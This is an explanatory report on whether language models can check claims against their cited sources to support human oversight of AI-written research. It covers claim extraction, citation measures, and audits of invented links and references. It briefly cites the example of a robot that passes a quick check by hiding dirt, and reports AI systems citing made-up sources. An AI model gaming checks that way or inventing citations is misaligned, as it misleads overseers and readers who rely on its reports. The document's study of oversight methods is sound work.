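# Trusting language models to check claims against sources: how reliable it is, and whether it can support human oversight of AI-written research

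## What checking a claim against its source means, and why overseers want models to do it

Source checking means comparing a statement with the document cited for it to see whether the document supports the statement. Editors and referees do this by hand. In recent years researchers have also tried using large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, largely because these models now write research reports faster than people can check them.

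Most of these reports come from deep research agents, AI systems that search the web over many steps and write a long text with citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cited but Not Verified* that one report can draw on hundreds of web pages. The agent needs only minutes to produce it. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) write in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that the main burden for a careful reader is then tracing which passage supports which sentence.

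Suppose a reviewer has an hour to check a report with 300 cited claims. In an experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 online workers researched whether AI-generated sentences were accurate and averaged 25.2 ratings an hour. At that pace the whole report would take about twelve hours, so the reviewer will check perhaps one claim in twelve and accept the rest unchecked. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, already had the source document and still needed about four minutes per example. At that rate 300 claims would take twenty hours, though they looked only at cases that had given trouble before. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking a single hard claim in an expert-level report takes hours.

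The number of reports is growing too. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) point out in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at once in October 2026, more than human referees could read in any reasonable time.

### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers study problems like this under the name *scalable oversight*, which refers to methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge well, or in such quantity, without help.

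The phrase "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which considered what to do when thorough checks take too long to run every time. In its example, trainers would ideally reward a cleaning robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can inspect every training run for that long. The trainers instead use quicker signals, such as "is there any visible dirt on the floor?", which a robot can satisfy by hiding the mess. Amodei and colleagues suggested combining a few thorough checks with many quick, imperfect ones.

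*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the focus to supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". People answered hard exam questions, and questions about stories they had no time to read, with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes. Together they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than people without help. Bowman's later *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* narrowed the question to how people can supervise a model's truthfulness in fields they do not fully understand. Other scalable oversight methods include debate between models before a human judge and critique of one model's output by another.

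The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) names both cost and difficulty as causes of the oversight problem. Google DeepMind researchers now prefer the term "amplified oversight" when the problem is difficulty, because, as Jain and colleagues explain, "scalable" can also mean covering a large number of inputs. Source checking is at first a problem of volume, but it also becomes one of difficulty when the reviewer couldn't understand the cited paper.

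Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before that output exceeds what experts can understand. They also know of no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

### The task and its verdicts

Call the AI system that produced the report the *writer*, and the language model that compares its claims with their sources the *checker*. The checker receives a document D and a statement s, and returns one of three verdicts:

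- *Supported*: a reader of D could conclude that, going by D, s is true.
- *Contradicted*: a reader of D could conclude that, going by D, s is false.
- *Not addressed*: D settles the matter neither way.

Much of the research uses only two verdicts. Seo and colleagues, who tested thirteen checkers on examples from fourteen datasets, ask only whether a statement is attributable to the document, and they count contradictions as "not attributable". Onweller and colleagues use a fact-check score that is zero whether the cited page contradicts the claim, omits it or leaves the matter uncertain. This simplifies scoring but hides a distinction the reviewer needs, because a contradicted claim probably needs correcting, while a claim that the source does not address may be true and need only a better citation.

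Much of the field takes its definition of "supports" from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). The paper defines *attribution* as the accurate use of source documents to support generated text. A statement s is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to P, s".

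The main example is the statement that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. The paragraph does not give his age at the release, but a reader can work it out from the dates, so the statement counts as attributable to the source. Other inferences are less clear, such as concluding that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes from the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes). A reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the times all refer to the theatrical versions. Attribution in this sense depends on what ordinary readers would accept, and they will not always agree.

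The test is otherwise strict. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to reject an output that rewords the source misleadingly, omits important context or changes even a slight detail. The whole output fails if any part of it is unsupported. The researchers deliberately did not test whether the source itself was true, and suggested that anyone who wants to judge factuality should measure the source's quality separately.

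### Truth, support and a fair picture

Three separate questions are easy to confuse: whether a claim is true, whether the cited source supports it, and whether the report as a whole gives a fair picture. Suppose a report on later school start times cites the Northfield School newsletter for two claims. The first is that pupils there slept 40 minutes longer after the change. The newsletter gives that figure, so it supports the claim, but the claim is false because the newsletter's editor misread the sleep survey, which found an increase of 14 minutes. The second is that absences at Northfield fell that year. This is true, but the newsletter doesn't support it because it contains nothing about absences.

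Even with both sentences corrected, the report would mislead if its writer found five schools that had made the change, saw no gain in sleep at four of them, and described only Northfield.

Real reports contain the same mismatches. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, describes a case in which the writer correctly priced one software company's purchase of another at 35 billion dollars but cited a web page that had never existed. In another case, the writer dated the end of a British competition inquiry into Amazon to February 2024, but the timetable on the cited government page gave 3 November. A checker with access to the page can catch the wrong date. The made-up link also fails a source check, even though the price is correct.

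Huang and colleagues object that citation checking misses claims without a citation and treats support from one text as scientific consensus, when the text may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. They therefore compare each claim with the wider literature and label it supported, inconclusive or contradictory. This is more useful but takes much more work, because a person or model must find the literature. Conversely, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, notes that a report can score well on overall quality while individual citations in it remain unverifiable.

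A verdict of "supported" applies only to the one statement and the one document that were checked. Mathematical proof software has a similar limit. Eigner and colleagues stress that when it accepts a proof, it certifies only the formal statement it received, which may differ from the theorem the author had in mind. If "odd" is misread as "prime", for example, the resulting formal statement can still pass the software's tests.

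### The argument for using models

Why would an overseer want such a narrow verdict, and from a language model? The argument has four premises.

1. Comparing a text with another text is easier than producing the research or judging it.
2. Language models make the comparison well enough.
3. The errors that matter show up as unsupported claims.
4. People can act on the checker's flags.

All four are empirical, and the argument needs all of them. The early evidence is mixed.

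Comparing a claim with its source is easier partly because it can take less expertise. The reviewer of the Northfield report needs the newsletter but no training in sleep science. Language models also often recognise a right answer more reliably than they produce one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models could verify a fact before they could state it unprompted. But after further training on a changed version of the fact, the models accepted both the old answer and the new one. They were working from memory, without a document, so the result only indirectly supports source checking. It does suggest one reason to give the checker the document.

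Experts have trouble verifying claims, which counts against this premise. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to verify claims from AI-written reports in their own fields, and mixed in hidden test claims whose answers the researchers knew. The specialists got 60.8% of the test claims right. Their task was harder than comparing a claim with one document, because they had to search and weigh the literature. The result is still relevant because an hour with a single source will not settle every claim that a reviewer cares about.

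Jain and colleagues' AI rater, which searched the web for evidence, judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average human rater. This is encouraging, but the humans were online workers not selected for fact-checking skill, so beating them is a low bar. Whether 87.7% is enough depends on what happens to the sentences the AI rater gets wrong.

The premise about errors looks like the weakest of the four, though it has some support. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) labelled 256 numerical claims in papers by AI research agents. Of the numbers without proper support, about four in five existed in the agent's own files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A source check looks for this kind of broken link between claim and source, provided the checker asks where the number belongs. Merely searching the files for the number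 accepted 87–95% of the misattributed ones. Even a correct link proves little about the science, because a number can come from exactly the run that the paper names and the experiment can still be worthless. Checking single claims also won't reveal the four schools that the writer left out.

Whether people can act on flags depends on how they receive them. In a small test of reviewers in *FactReview* (2026), the system's claim-by-claim reports cut average review time by 74.1% and raised the number of problems found per paper from 5.6 to 9.4. The specialists in the study by Huang and colleagues also did much better as auditors. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9% over four rounds of judging verdicts and evidence that AI agents proposed. But Jain and colleagues found that raters who saw the model's verdict, explanation and confidence tended to follow the verdict when it was wrong.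 This *over-reliance* can leave a reviewer worse off with the checker than without it.

### The steps and the basic measures

The work itself has a natural order:

1. Split the report into claims, each understandable on its own.
2. Find the cited source, and confirm that it exists and contains any words the writer quotes from it.
3. Judge whether the relevant passage supports the claim.
4. Where a claim rests on several passages or sources, combine them.
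5. Decide what to report when evidence is missing, partial or in conflict.
6. Measure how often the checker errs, including when someone tries to fool it.
7. Divide the claims between the checker and human reviewers.

A checker finds the cited source before judging whether it supports the claim, because a missing source is a different failure from one that doesn't support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) makes this distinction by separating citation existence from citation faithfulness.

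*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of how well a report's citations support its claims. *Citation recall* is the share of claims that their cited sources fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. A writer who cited many pages after every sentence could have high recall but low precision. In one of the paper's small examples, a text has three statements and eight citations. All three statements are fully supported, so recall is 100%, but only three of the citations count as supporting their statements, so precision is 37.5%.

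Liu and colleagues add a rule for partial support. For example, the sentence "Health benefits of cycling include improved cardiovascular health and lowered cholesterol levels" might cite one source for cardiovascular health and another for cholesterol. Neither source supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both citations count. Precision is (T_fs + T_ps)/N, where T_fs is the number of fully supporting citations, T_ps is the number of partially supporting citations that count under this rule, and N is the total number of citations.

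Two further measures describe the checker. The *detection rate* is the share of unsupported claims that it flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. Suppose 30 of the reviewer's 300 claims lack support. A checker that flags 24 of those 30 and 27 of the 270 supported claims has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Neither rate means much alone, because a checker that flags everything detects every error. The two rates together can still mislead, since they look respectable here even though more than half of the checker's 51 flags are false.

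## Splitting a report into claims that can be checked

Citation recall, detection rates and false-alarm rates are all calculated by counting claims, so they depend on what counts as one claim. A sentence in a research report can contain several claims or none. Before a program can judge whether a source supports a claim, it has to select the sentences that make checkable claims, split them into single claims, and add the context each claim needs to make sense alone.

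### One sentence, step by step

Suppose the report on school start times contains this passage:

> In September 2024 Northfield School moved its first lesson from 8:00 to 8:45, and surveyed its ninth-grade pupils before and after. By spring they slept 14 minutes longer and missed fewer days than pupils at Eastfield, probably because they no longer had to catch the early bus, which shows how much a small reform can achieve.

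The first step, *selection*, removes the ending of the second sentence, because no evidence could settle how much "a small reform can achieve". The rest stays. Splitting it gives three claims:

1. They slept 14 minutes longer.
2. They missed fewer days than pupils at Eastfield.
3. This was probably because they no longer had to catch the early bus.

None of these claims makes sense on its own. With its context restored, the first becomes "Ninth-grade pupils at Northfield School slept 14 minutes longer in spring 2025 than before the school moved its first lesson from 8:00 to 8:45 in September 2024." This rewrite required a choice, because the original could also mean 14 minutes longer than pupils at Eastfield, though the mention of a survey before and after makes a comparison over time more likely. The third claim is harder to rewrite, because the early bus might explain the sleep, the absences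 or both, and the passage doesn't make clear which.

Missing context can also be harder to notice than an unexplained "they". *FACTS & EVIDENCE* (Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim about headaches as a side effect of "this treatment", which can't be used to find evidence until someone names the treatment. The gap is less obvious in a sentence about falling unemployment in California, which nobody can check without knowing the year.

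Rewriting claims can hide errors. If the report gives the gain in sleep as 40 minutes and the model splitting the report "corrects" it to 14, the checker never sees the mistake. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore prompts the model to copy claims exactly as written, even implausible ones. This conflicts somewhat with restoring context, which requires adding words. Putting the added words in square brackets is a reasonable compromise, because a reviewer can then see which parts the model inferred.

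### From atomic facts to checkable claims

FActScore, an early method that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to score AI-written biographies, breaks all of a text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out in *VERISCORE* that FActScore leaves pronouns unresolved, as in "His notable film credits include The Game." SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, kept most of FActScore's prompt but added steps to rewrite vague references and discard irrelevant claims. The extra steps were slow, and Song and colleagues needed 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another. They also found that the relevance step sometimes discarded checkable claims.

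VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, defined as descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The model receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can resolve pronouns while extracting claims. Three annotators compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's on 120 items and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. They were asked to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce. Annotators comparing two lists can also easily overlook claims missing from both.

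Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, measured the missing claims directly. They used 396 answers, containing 6,490 sentences, that Microsoft Copilot had written from web searches. Three annotators marked which sentences contained a factual claim, and 63% did. The researchers then used GPT-4o to run four methods: SAFE, VeriScore, their own method Claimify, and DnD, a 2024 method that splits text into claims and restores their context in one prompt. The four methods produced 73,229 distinct claims in total.

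Claimify selects sentences, removes their uncheckable parts, looks for ambiguity, and then splits the sentences into claims. If the context does not resolve an ambiguity, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. It would probably drop the Northfield sentence because the reference to the early bus is ambiguous.

Metropolitansky and Larson measured three things:

- *Entailment*: whether each claim follows from the original text.
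- *Coverage*: whether the claims include the checkable details and leave out the rest. From "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a good method extracts both numbers and ignores "iconic".
- *Decontextualization*: whether missing context would change the result of a fact-check. A model writes the fullest version of each claim, searches for evidence for both versions, and compares the verdicts.

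The third test catches gaps that readers might miss. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but if he was talking about electric vehicles, a search might find him opposing regulation of something else.

| Method | Claims tested for entailment | Entailed | Checkable details captured | Uncheckable details left out | Enough context |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
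| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |

The evidence in the last column comes from Google Search. Macro F1 is an accuracy score out of 100 that here gives equal weight to checkable and uncheckable details. Claimify scored 83.7, VeriScore 62.5, SAFE 57.3 and DnD 56.2.

VeriScore's claims are almost always faithful, but it misses 44% of the checkable details. Missing details are worse for oversight than extra claims, because a reviewer can ignore a pointless claim but can't check one that was never extracted. The context scores hardly differ between methods. Even with Claimify, adding the missing context changed the verdict on 11.5% of claims. Some of these changes occurred because the checker searched the open web, where a vague claim brings up the wrong pages. A checker that already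 has the cited source avoids this problem, but it can still match a claim about "pupils" to the wrong group in that source.

Claimify's lead is less certain than the table suggests. The coverage scores exclude the sentences that Claimify dropped as ambiguous, which were 3.2% of the total with GPT-4o. When Metropolitansky and Larson repeated the test with Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3, Claimify's macro F1 was only 0.1 points higher than VeriScore's each time. Removing the selection step had a clearer effect, lowering Claimify's score from 83.7 to 54.4.

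More recent results are better on easy text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 factual answers, including biographies. One claim misstated the answer, 13 needed more context, and the model had missed three others. Extracting claims from expert-level reports is harder. In *DEER* (2025), Han, Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, which they chose for the task, extracted 90.7% of the claims that human annotators had identified. GPT-5.2 extracted 96.3%, at about 17 times the cost.

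Claims missed when the report is split lower the detection rate for the whole report. If a checker receives only 90.7% of the report's unsupported claims and flags 80% of those, it flags about 73% of the total.

### Which sentences a citation covers

Each claim also needs a source to check it against. Writers often put one citation at the end of a paragraph, and it is unclear how far back it reaches. Suppose a paragraph has four sentences, each with one claim, and a single citation after the last. The source supports the first, third and fourth sentences but not the second. Citation recall then depends on the rule:

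| Rule | Sentences matched to the source | Citation recall |
|---|---|---:|
| Own sentence only; skip uncited sentences | 4 | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Own sentence only; count uncited sentences as unsupported | 4 | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Own sentence and its immediate neighbours | 3, 4 | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| All preceding uncited sentences in the paragraph | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 of 4 (75%) |

The 100% score is the most misleading, because it hides the unsupported second sentence altogether.

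Researchers use different rules to decide which citations apply to a sentence. In *DeepScholar-Bench*, Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) let a sentence be supported by sources cited in it or in the sentence directly before or after it. When they widened this window from zero to five sentences, the share of supported sentences rose for every system they tested. They note that wide windows make it harder for readers to connect a claim with its source. Onweller and colleagues apply a closing citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage.

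Han and colleagues look in the other direction. A model identifies which earlier sentences a sentence depends on, and the sentence inherits their citations. In symbols, the candidate sources for sentence s_i are

V(s_i) = C(s_i) ∪ ⋃_{k ∈ R(s_i)} C(s_k),

where C(s) is the set of citations attached to a sentence and R(s_i) is the set of earlier sentences that s_i relies on. In their example, a cited sentence reports a record efficiency for solar cells, and the next sentence explains the gain by the cells' layered materials. The second sentence inherits the first one's citation, but a later claim that the panels can survive a hurricane inherits nothing. Inherited sources are only candidates, so the checker still has to confirm that they support the claim. This suits writers who cite a source once and then discuss it. It would not help with the four-sentence paragraph above, where the citation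 comes last.

A model can also decide case by case which citations belong to each sentence. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses a model this way in a procedure that traces errors through the stages of a deep research system. The procedure distinguishes invented content from content that had a source the writer failed to cite. On 50 sentences, the whole procedure gave the same label as human annotators 76% of the time.

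Several citations at the end of one sentence cause less trouble. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), annotators examined 71 such sentences and, in all of them, applied every citation to every fact. A program can therefore attach all of a sentence's citations to each claim it splits off, but it should then check the claim against the sources together. Onweller and colleagues score the sentence against each citation separately, so a sentence that draws half its content from each of two sources will probably fail both checks.

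### What splitting loses

Some statements lose part of their meaning when split. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence claiming that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. "Andrew Johnson was impeached" is easy to confirm, but it leaves out the more interesting claim, that his impeachment led to the later norm. Metropolitansky and Larson found the same problem when one method split a sentence about music releasing brain chemicals such as dopamine into "Music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals" and "Dopamine is a brain chemical". Both claims could be true even if music did not release any dopamine.

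Comparisons can fail in a similar way. A report may say that Northfield's pupils missed six days and Eastfield's missed nine, and a source may support each number. But if the first number covers one term and the second covers a full year, the comparison is invalid.

Hedges and attributions are also easy to lose. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a model turned Einstein's recognition that light travels at a constant speed into a plain statement about light. That change is harmless, but if "the head teacher believes absences fell" becomes "absences fell", the source must now show that absences did fall. The checking prompt in *CompareDR* (2026) includes an instruction to keep all conditions, dates, denominators and qualifications, but this helps only if the splitting step kept them.

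Checking claims one at a time can also miss false impressions created by combining them. Suppose the report describes Northfield's new timetable and then adds that absences fell. Both claims pass, but readers will assume that the timetable was the cause, even if absences fell the year before it began. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces a set of texts for testing whether checkers catch this kind of error. A model wrote them by altering summaries of books and television episodes, keeping the individual claims correct but distorting the story as a whole.

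Splitting a report into claims also loses its emphasis, because every claim counts equally. A report could devote five paragraphs to a minor benefit and one clause to a serious harm and still get a perfect score. *Beyond Precision* (2026) partly addresses this by also measuring how many of the relevant facts a text covers, taking their importance into account, but someone has to collect those facts first.

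### How finely to split

Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which divides into one claim per state but could be split further, down to "California exists".

Such trivial claims inflate the score. For example, SAFE extracted four claims from a sentence that called Longwood House one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the source supports only the first two, the sentence scores 50%, although its main point is unsupported and it would score zero if checked as a whole.

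When a whole sentence is checked at once, the single verdict does not show which part is wrong. Checking this way may also miss errors. When Boonsanong and colleagues removed the splitting step from their system, its accuracy dropped significantly. But poor splitting also causes errors. Of 30 wrong verdicts they examined, eight came from badly formed claims.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits a sentence only when it seems complicated. A model lists the pairs of people, things or dates that the sentence connects, and a program treats these pairs as links in a network. If every item can be reached from every other in three links or fewer, the checker judges the whole sentence. Otherwise it judges each link separately, with the full sentence as context, then rewrites any unresolved parts as claims and searches for new evidence.

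This requires fewer checks. With the small model GPT-4o mini, SAFE checked about 94 claims per answer and VeriScore 34, while ElementCheck checked about 18 sentences. On the 2,468 sentences that both ElementCheck and VeriScore covered, they were about equally accurate at separating supported from unsupported sentences (73.8% and 74.4%, averaged over the two classes). With three possible verdicts, ElementCheck scored higher, at 57.1% to 51.8%. Neither score is high, but the comparison suggests that splitting every sentence is often unnecessary.

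For a human reviewer, the best default seems to be to split a sentence only where its parts could be true or false independently. Any causal link or comparison between the parts should be a claim of its own, and the reviewer should see the original sentence beside its claims. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even their method only partly handles arguments spread over several paragraphs. Someone still has to read the report's conclusions and check whether they follow from the claims that passed.

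## Confirming that the source exists and contains the quoted words

Once each claim has a citation, a program can try to fetch the source. Suppose the report on school start times cites the Northfield newsletter by its web address. The address may not work, the newsletter may never have existed, or the report may quote words that aren't in the newsletter. Ordinary software can catch most of these problems with little or no help from a language model, so it is practical to check every citation.

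### Dead links and invented ones

A web server returns status code 200 if it finds the requested page and 404 if it doesn't. But a 404 doesn't show whether the page has disappeared or never existed. The difference matters to a reviewer because a page that has disappeared may still support the claim and survive in an archive, whereas an invented address suggests that the writer had no source.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch separate the two cases by looking up every failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive has a copy from any date, they classify the address as stale. If it has none, they classify it as hallucinated, meaning that the AI system probably made it up.

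They tested two collections of AI-written answers. The first contains 53,090 web addresses from reports on 100 research questions. The main results cover the 23,269 addresses from ten systems made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of the addresses didn't work, and 3.0% to 13.3% were apparently invented. The second collection has 168,021 addresses from three models that answered experts' questions in 32 fields. Overall, 8.2% of these didn't work, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Individual models varied more across fields. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine.

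Google's deep research agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented the largest share of its addresses, 13.3%. It cited about 113 pages per report, so a typical report contained about 15 invented addresses. OpenAI's agent cited 41 pages per report and invented 3.5% of the addresses, below the 4.8% average for ordinary models with web search, so longer reports don't necessarily contain a larger share of invented addresses. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they couldn't inspect either system.

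The archive test can err in both directions. It counts a real page as invented if the archive never saved it, and an invented address as stale if the archive saved an error page there. Rao and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds, partly because they didn't count an address as a failure if it blocked their program, but gaps in the archive inflate the estimates. A "hallucinated" label on a single citation is best treated as a strong suspicion, which a quick web search may settle.

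### Letting the writer test its own links

Rao and colleagues turned their test into urlhealth, an 83-line program that labels a web address live, dead, likely hallucinated or unknown. They gave it to three models answering 435 questions, so that the models could test their citations and replace bad ones before finishing.

| Model | Failed without the tool | Failed with the tool | Unknown with the tool |
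|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, though the 0.6% for GPT-5.1 may be too low. In a second count in the same paper, which covers every address the model proposed, 0.6% were dead and another 1.8% were likely hallucinated. The improvement also depends on the model using the tool properly. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, still had 7.5% bad addresses in its final answers because it kept proposing ones that the tool had already rejected, for up to 14 rounds.

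The unknown addresses are harder to reduce. Many academic publishers block automated requests or put papers behind a paywall, and some busy sites, including Reddit, refuse programs that send many requests. Reddit supplied 18% of GPT-5.1's citations in the larger collection. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of the unknown addresses in an automated browser that loads pages as a person's would. Of these, 32% showed a normal page, 57% led to a paywall or other barrier on a working site, and 11% were dead.

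They count the first two groups together as "not dead". This is fair for the sites but less certain for individual pages, because a site may block a program without checking whether the page exists. The status of an invented address on a publisher's site could therefore stay unknown indefinitely.

At these rates, a report with 300 cited addresses would have 30 to 60 whose status is unknown. The reviewer should see these as a separate group, because counting them as valid would hide some invented addresses, while counting them as invented would mostly produce false alarms. A person with library access can open many of them, and will have to do so anyway for the checker to compare the claim with the text.

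### References that match no real paper

Research papers usually cite a work by its authors, title and year, so a program has to search bibliographic databases for a matching record and allow for misspelled or shortened titles. *GhostCite* (2026) applied this method to 2.2 million citations in papers from AI and computer security conferences, and flagged 2,530 whose titles scored below 0.9 for similarity to the closest match. Lowering that threshold would flag fewer typing errors but accept more invented titles that resemble real ones.

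The program should compare the whole record, because a made-up reference can include a real identifier. Rao and colleagues describe an early case in which ChatGPT gave five references on a medical topic. None of the titles existed, but their catalogue numbers from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, belonged to real papers on other subjects.

Simply asking a language model whether a reference is real works badly. The models in *GhostCite* averaged 38% accuracy on this task, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Researchers don't always check references themselves. Rao and colleagues summarise a survey from the same project in which 87% of respondents said they always verify AI-generated citations, yet 42% copied reference entries without checking them.

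Two audits from May 2026 used database matching on a much larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, and three servers for preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. A program looked up each title in an index of known works and found 95.1% of them. GPT-4o-mini then removed references to non-academic sources and repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. A Google Scholar search found some of these.

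Some references went unmatched even before ChatGPT, usually because of formatting errors or obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues use that rate as a baseline and attribute the rise above it to language models. By August 2025, the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology preprints) to 1.91% on SSRN (mainly social science). If the trend continued through December, these four collections gained an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025.

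The other audit, a research letter in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, judged each reference individually. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a program retrieved the record for each reference's PubMed number and compared it with the citation. It filtered out likely false alarms among the mismatches, then searched four databases for the remaining works. The audit counted a reference as fabricated if the work appeared in none of them, and as an ordinary error if the work was real but had the wrong number. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

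| | Zhao and colleagues | *Lancet* audit |
|---|---|---|
| References checked | 111 million | 97.1 million |
| What counts as invented | Rise in unmatched titles above the earlier baseline | A cited work that appears in none of four databases |
| Identifies individual references | No | Yes |
| Errors | Subtracts the earlier rate of ordinary errors | About 9% of flagged references are false alarms; share missed unknown |
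| Number invented | 146,932 in 2025 (estimate) | 4,046 from January 2023 to February 2026 |

Estimates of the share of fabricated references differ about 20-fold even for similar papers. The *Lancet* audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers by the end of 2025, or roughly 0.013% of references, given about 39 checked references per paper. Zhao and colleagues estimate 0.27% for PubMed Central in August 2025.

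Much of the gap probably comes from which references each audit included. HealthDay (2026) reports that the *Lancet* audit excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed number. A fabricated paper has no PubMed number of its own, so the audit could catch it only if the reference carried another paper's number. Practical Neurology adds that Topaz and colleagues measured how many flagged references were fabricated, but not how many fabricated references they missed. Anything besides fabrication that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate the larger estimate. The true number for biomedical papers probably lies between the two estimates.

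For checking a single report, the *Lancet* method is more useful because it shows which references to investigate, though it should also cover references without a PubMed number. It's also worth checking every reference, since 2,564 of the 2,810 papers with fabricated references had only one or two. If one of 40 references is fabricated, a reviewer who checks five at random has a one-in-eight chance of finding it.

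Existing safeguards miss most invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to the preprint server arXiv get past its moderators. They traced biology preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the *Lancet* audit.

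A made-up reference can eventually pass this check if enough papers copy it. Google Scholar creates entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries for works that don't exist. Their program accepted a title if several papers cited it consistently, so it would also accept a made-up title that enough authors had copied. A safer rule is to require a record from the publisher or a copy of the work.

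### The KPMG report

Some references are only partly invented. In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on customer experience and AI agents, with 45 citations. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five pointed accurately to a real source. Another 28 had wrong titles or other errors but seemed to refer to real pages, and 12 were too vague to trace. One of the 12 gave only the names of a Czech bank and its internet banking service, and the year. GPTZero sells a citation-checking tool and so has an interest in finding errors, but it published its verdict on every citation.

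KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026. The bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and other organisations had told the *Financial Times* that the report described their AI use incorrectly, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*.

GPTZero also judged whether the 33 traceable sources supported the report's case studies. Only one of the five accurate citations led to a source that fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 flawed ones. In this small sample, an accurate citation was no sign that the source supported the claim. In one case, the report cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI as evidence that a Japanese railway uses AI agents. In another, the "agents" in the cited source were human employees.

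### Quotations that a program can match

A writer can make checking easier by attaching a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A program can then search the source for those words, and the reviewer can compare the claim with the quotation without opening the source.

In 2022, Menick and colleagues at DeepMind used human feedback to train GopherCite, a model that answers questions using exact quotations from retrieved documents. Rao and colleagues report that 80% of its answers to one set of questions were plausible and supported by the quoted evidence. Menick and colleagues warned that supported claims can still be false.

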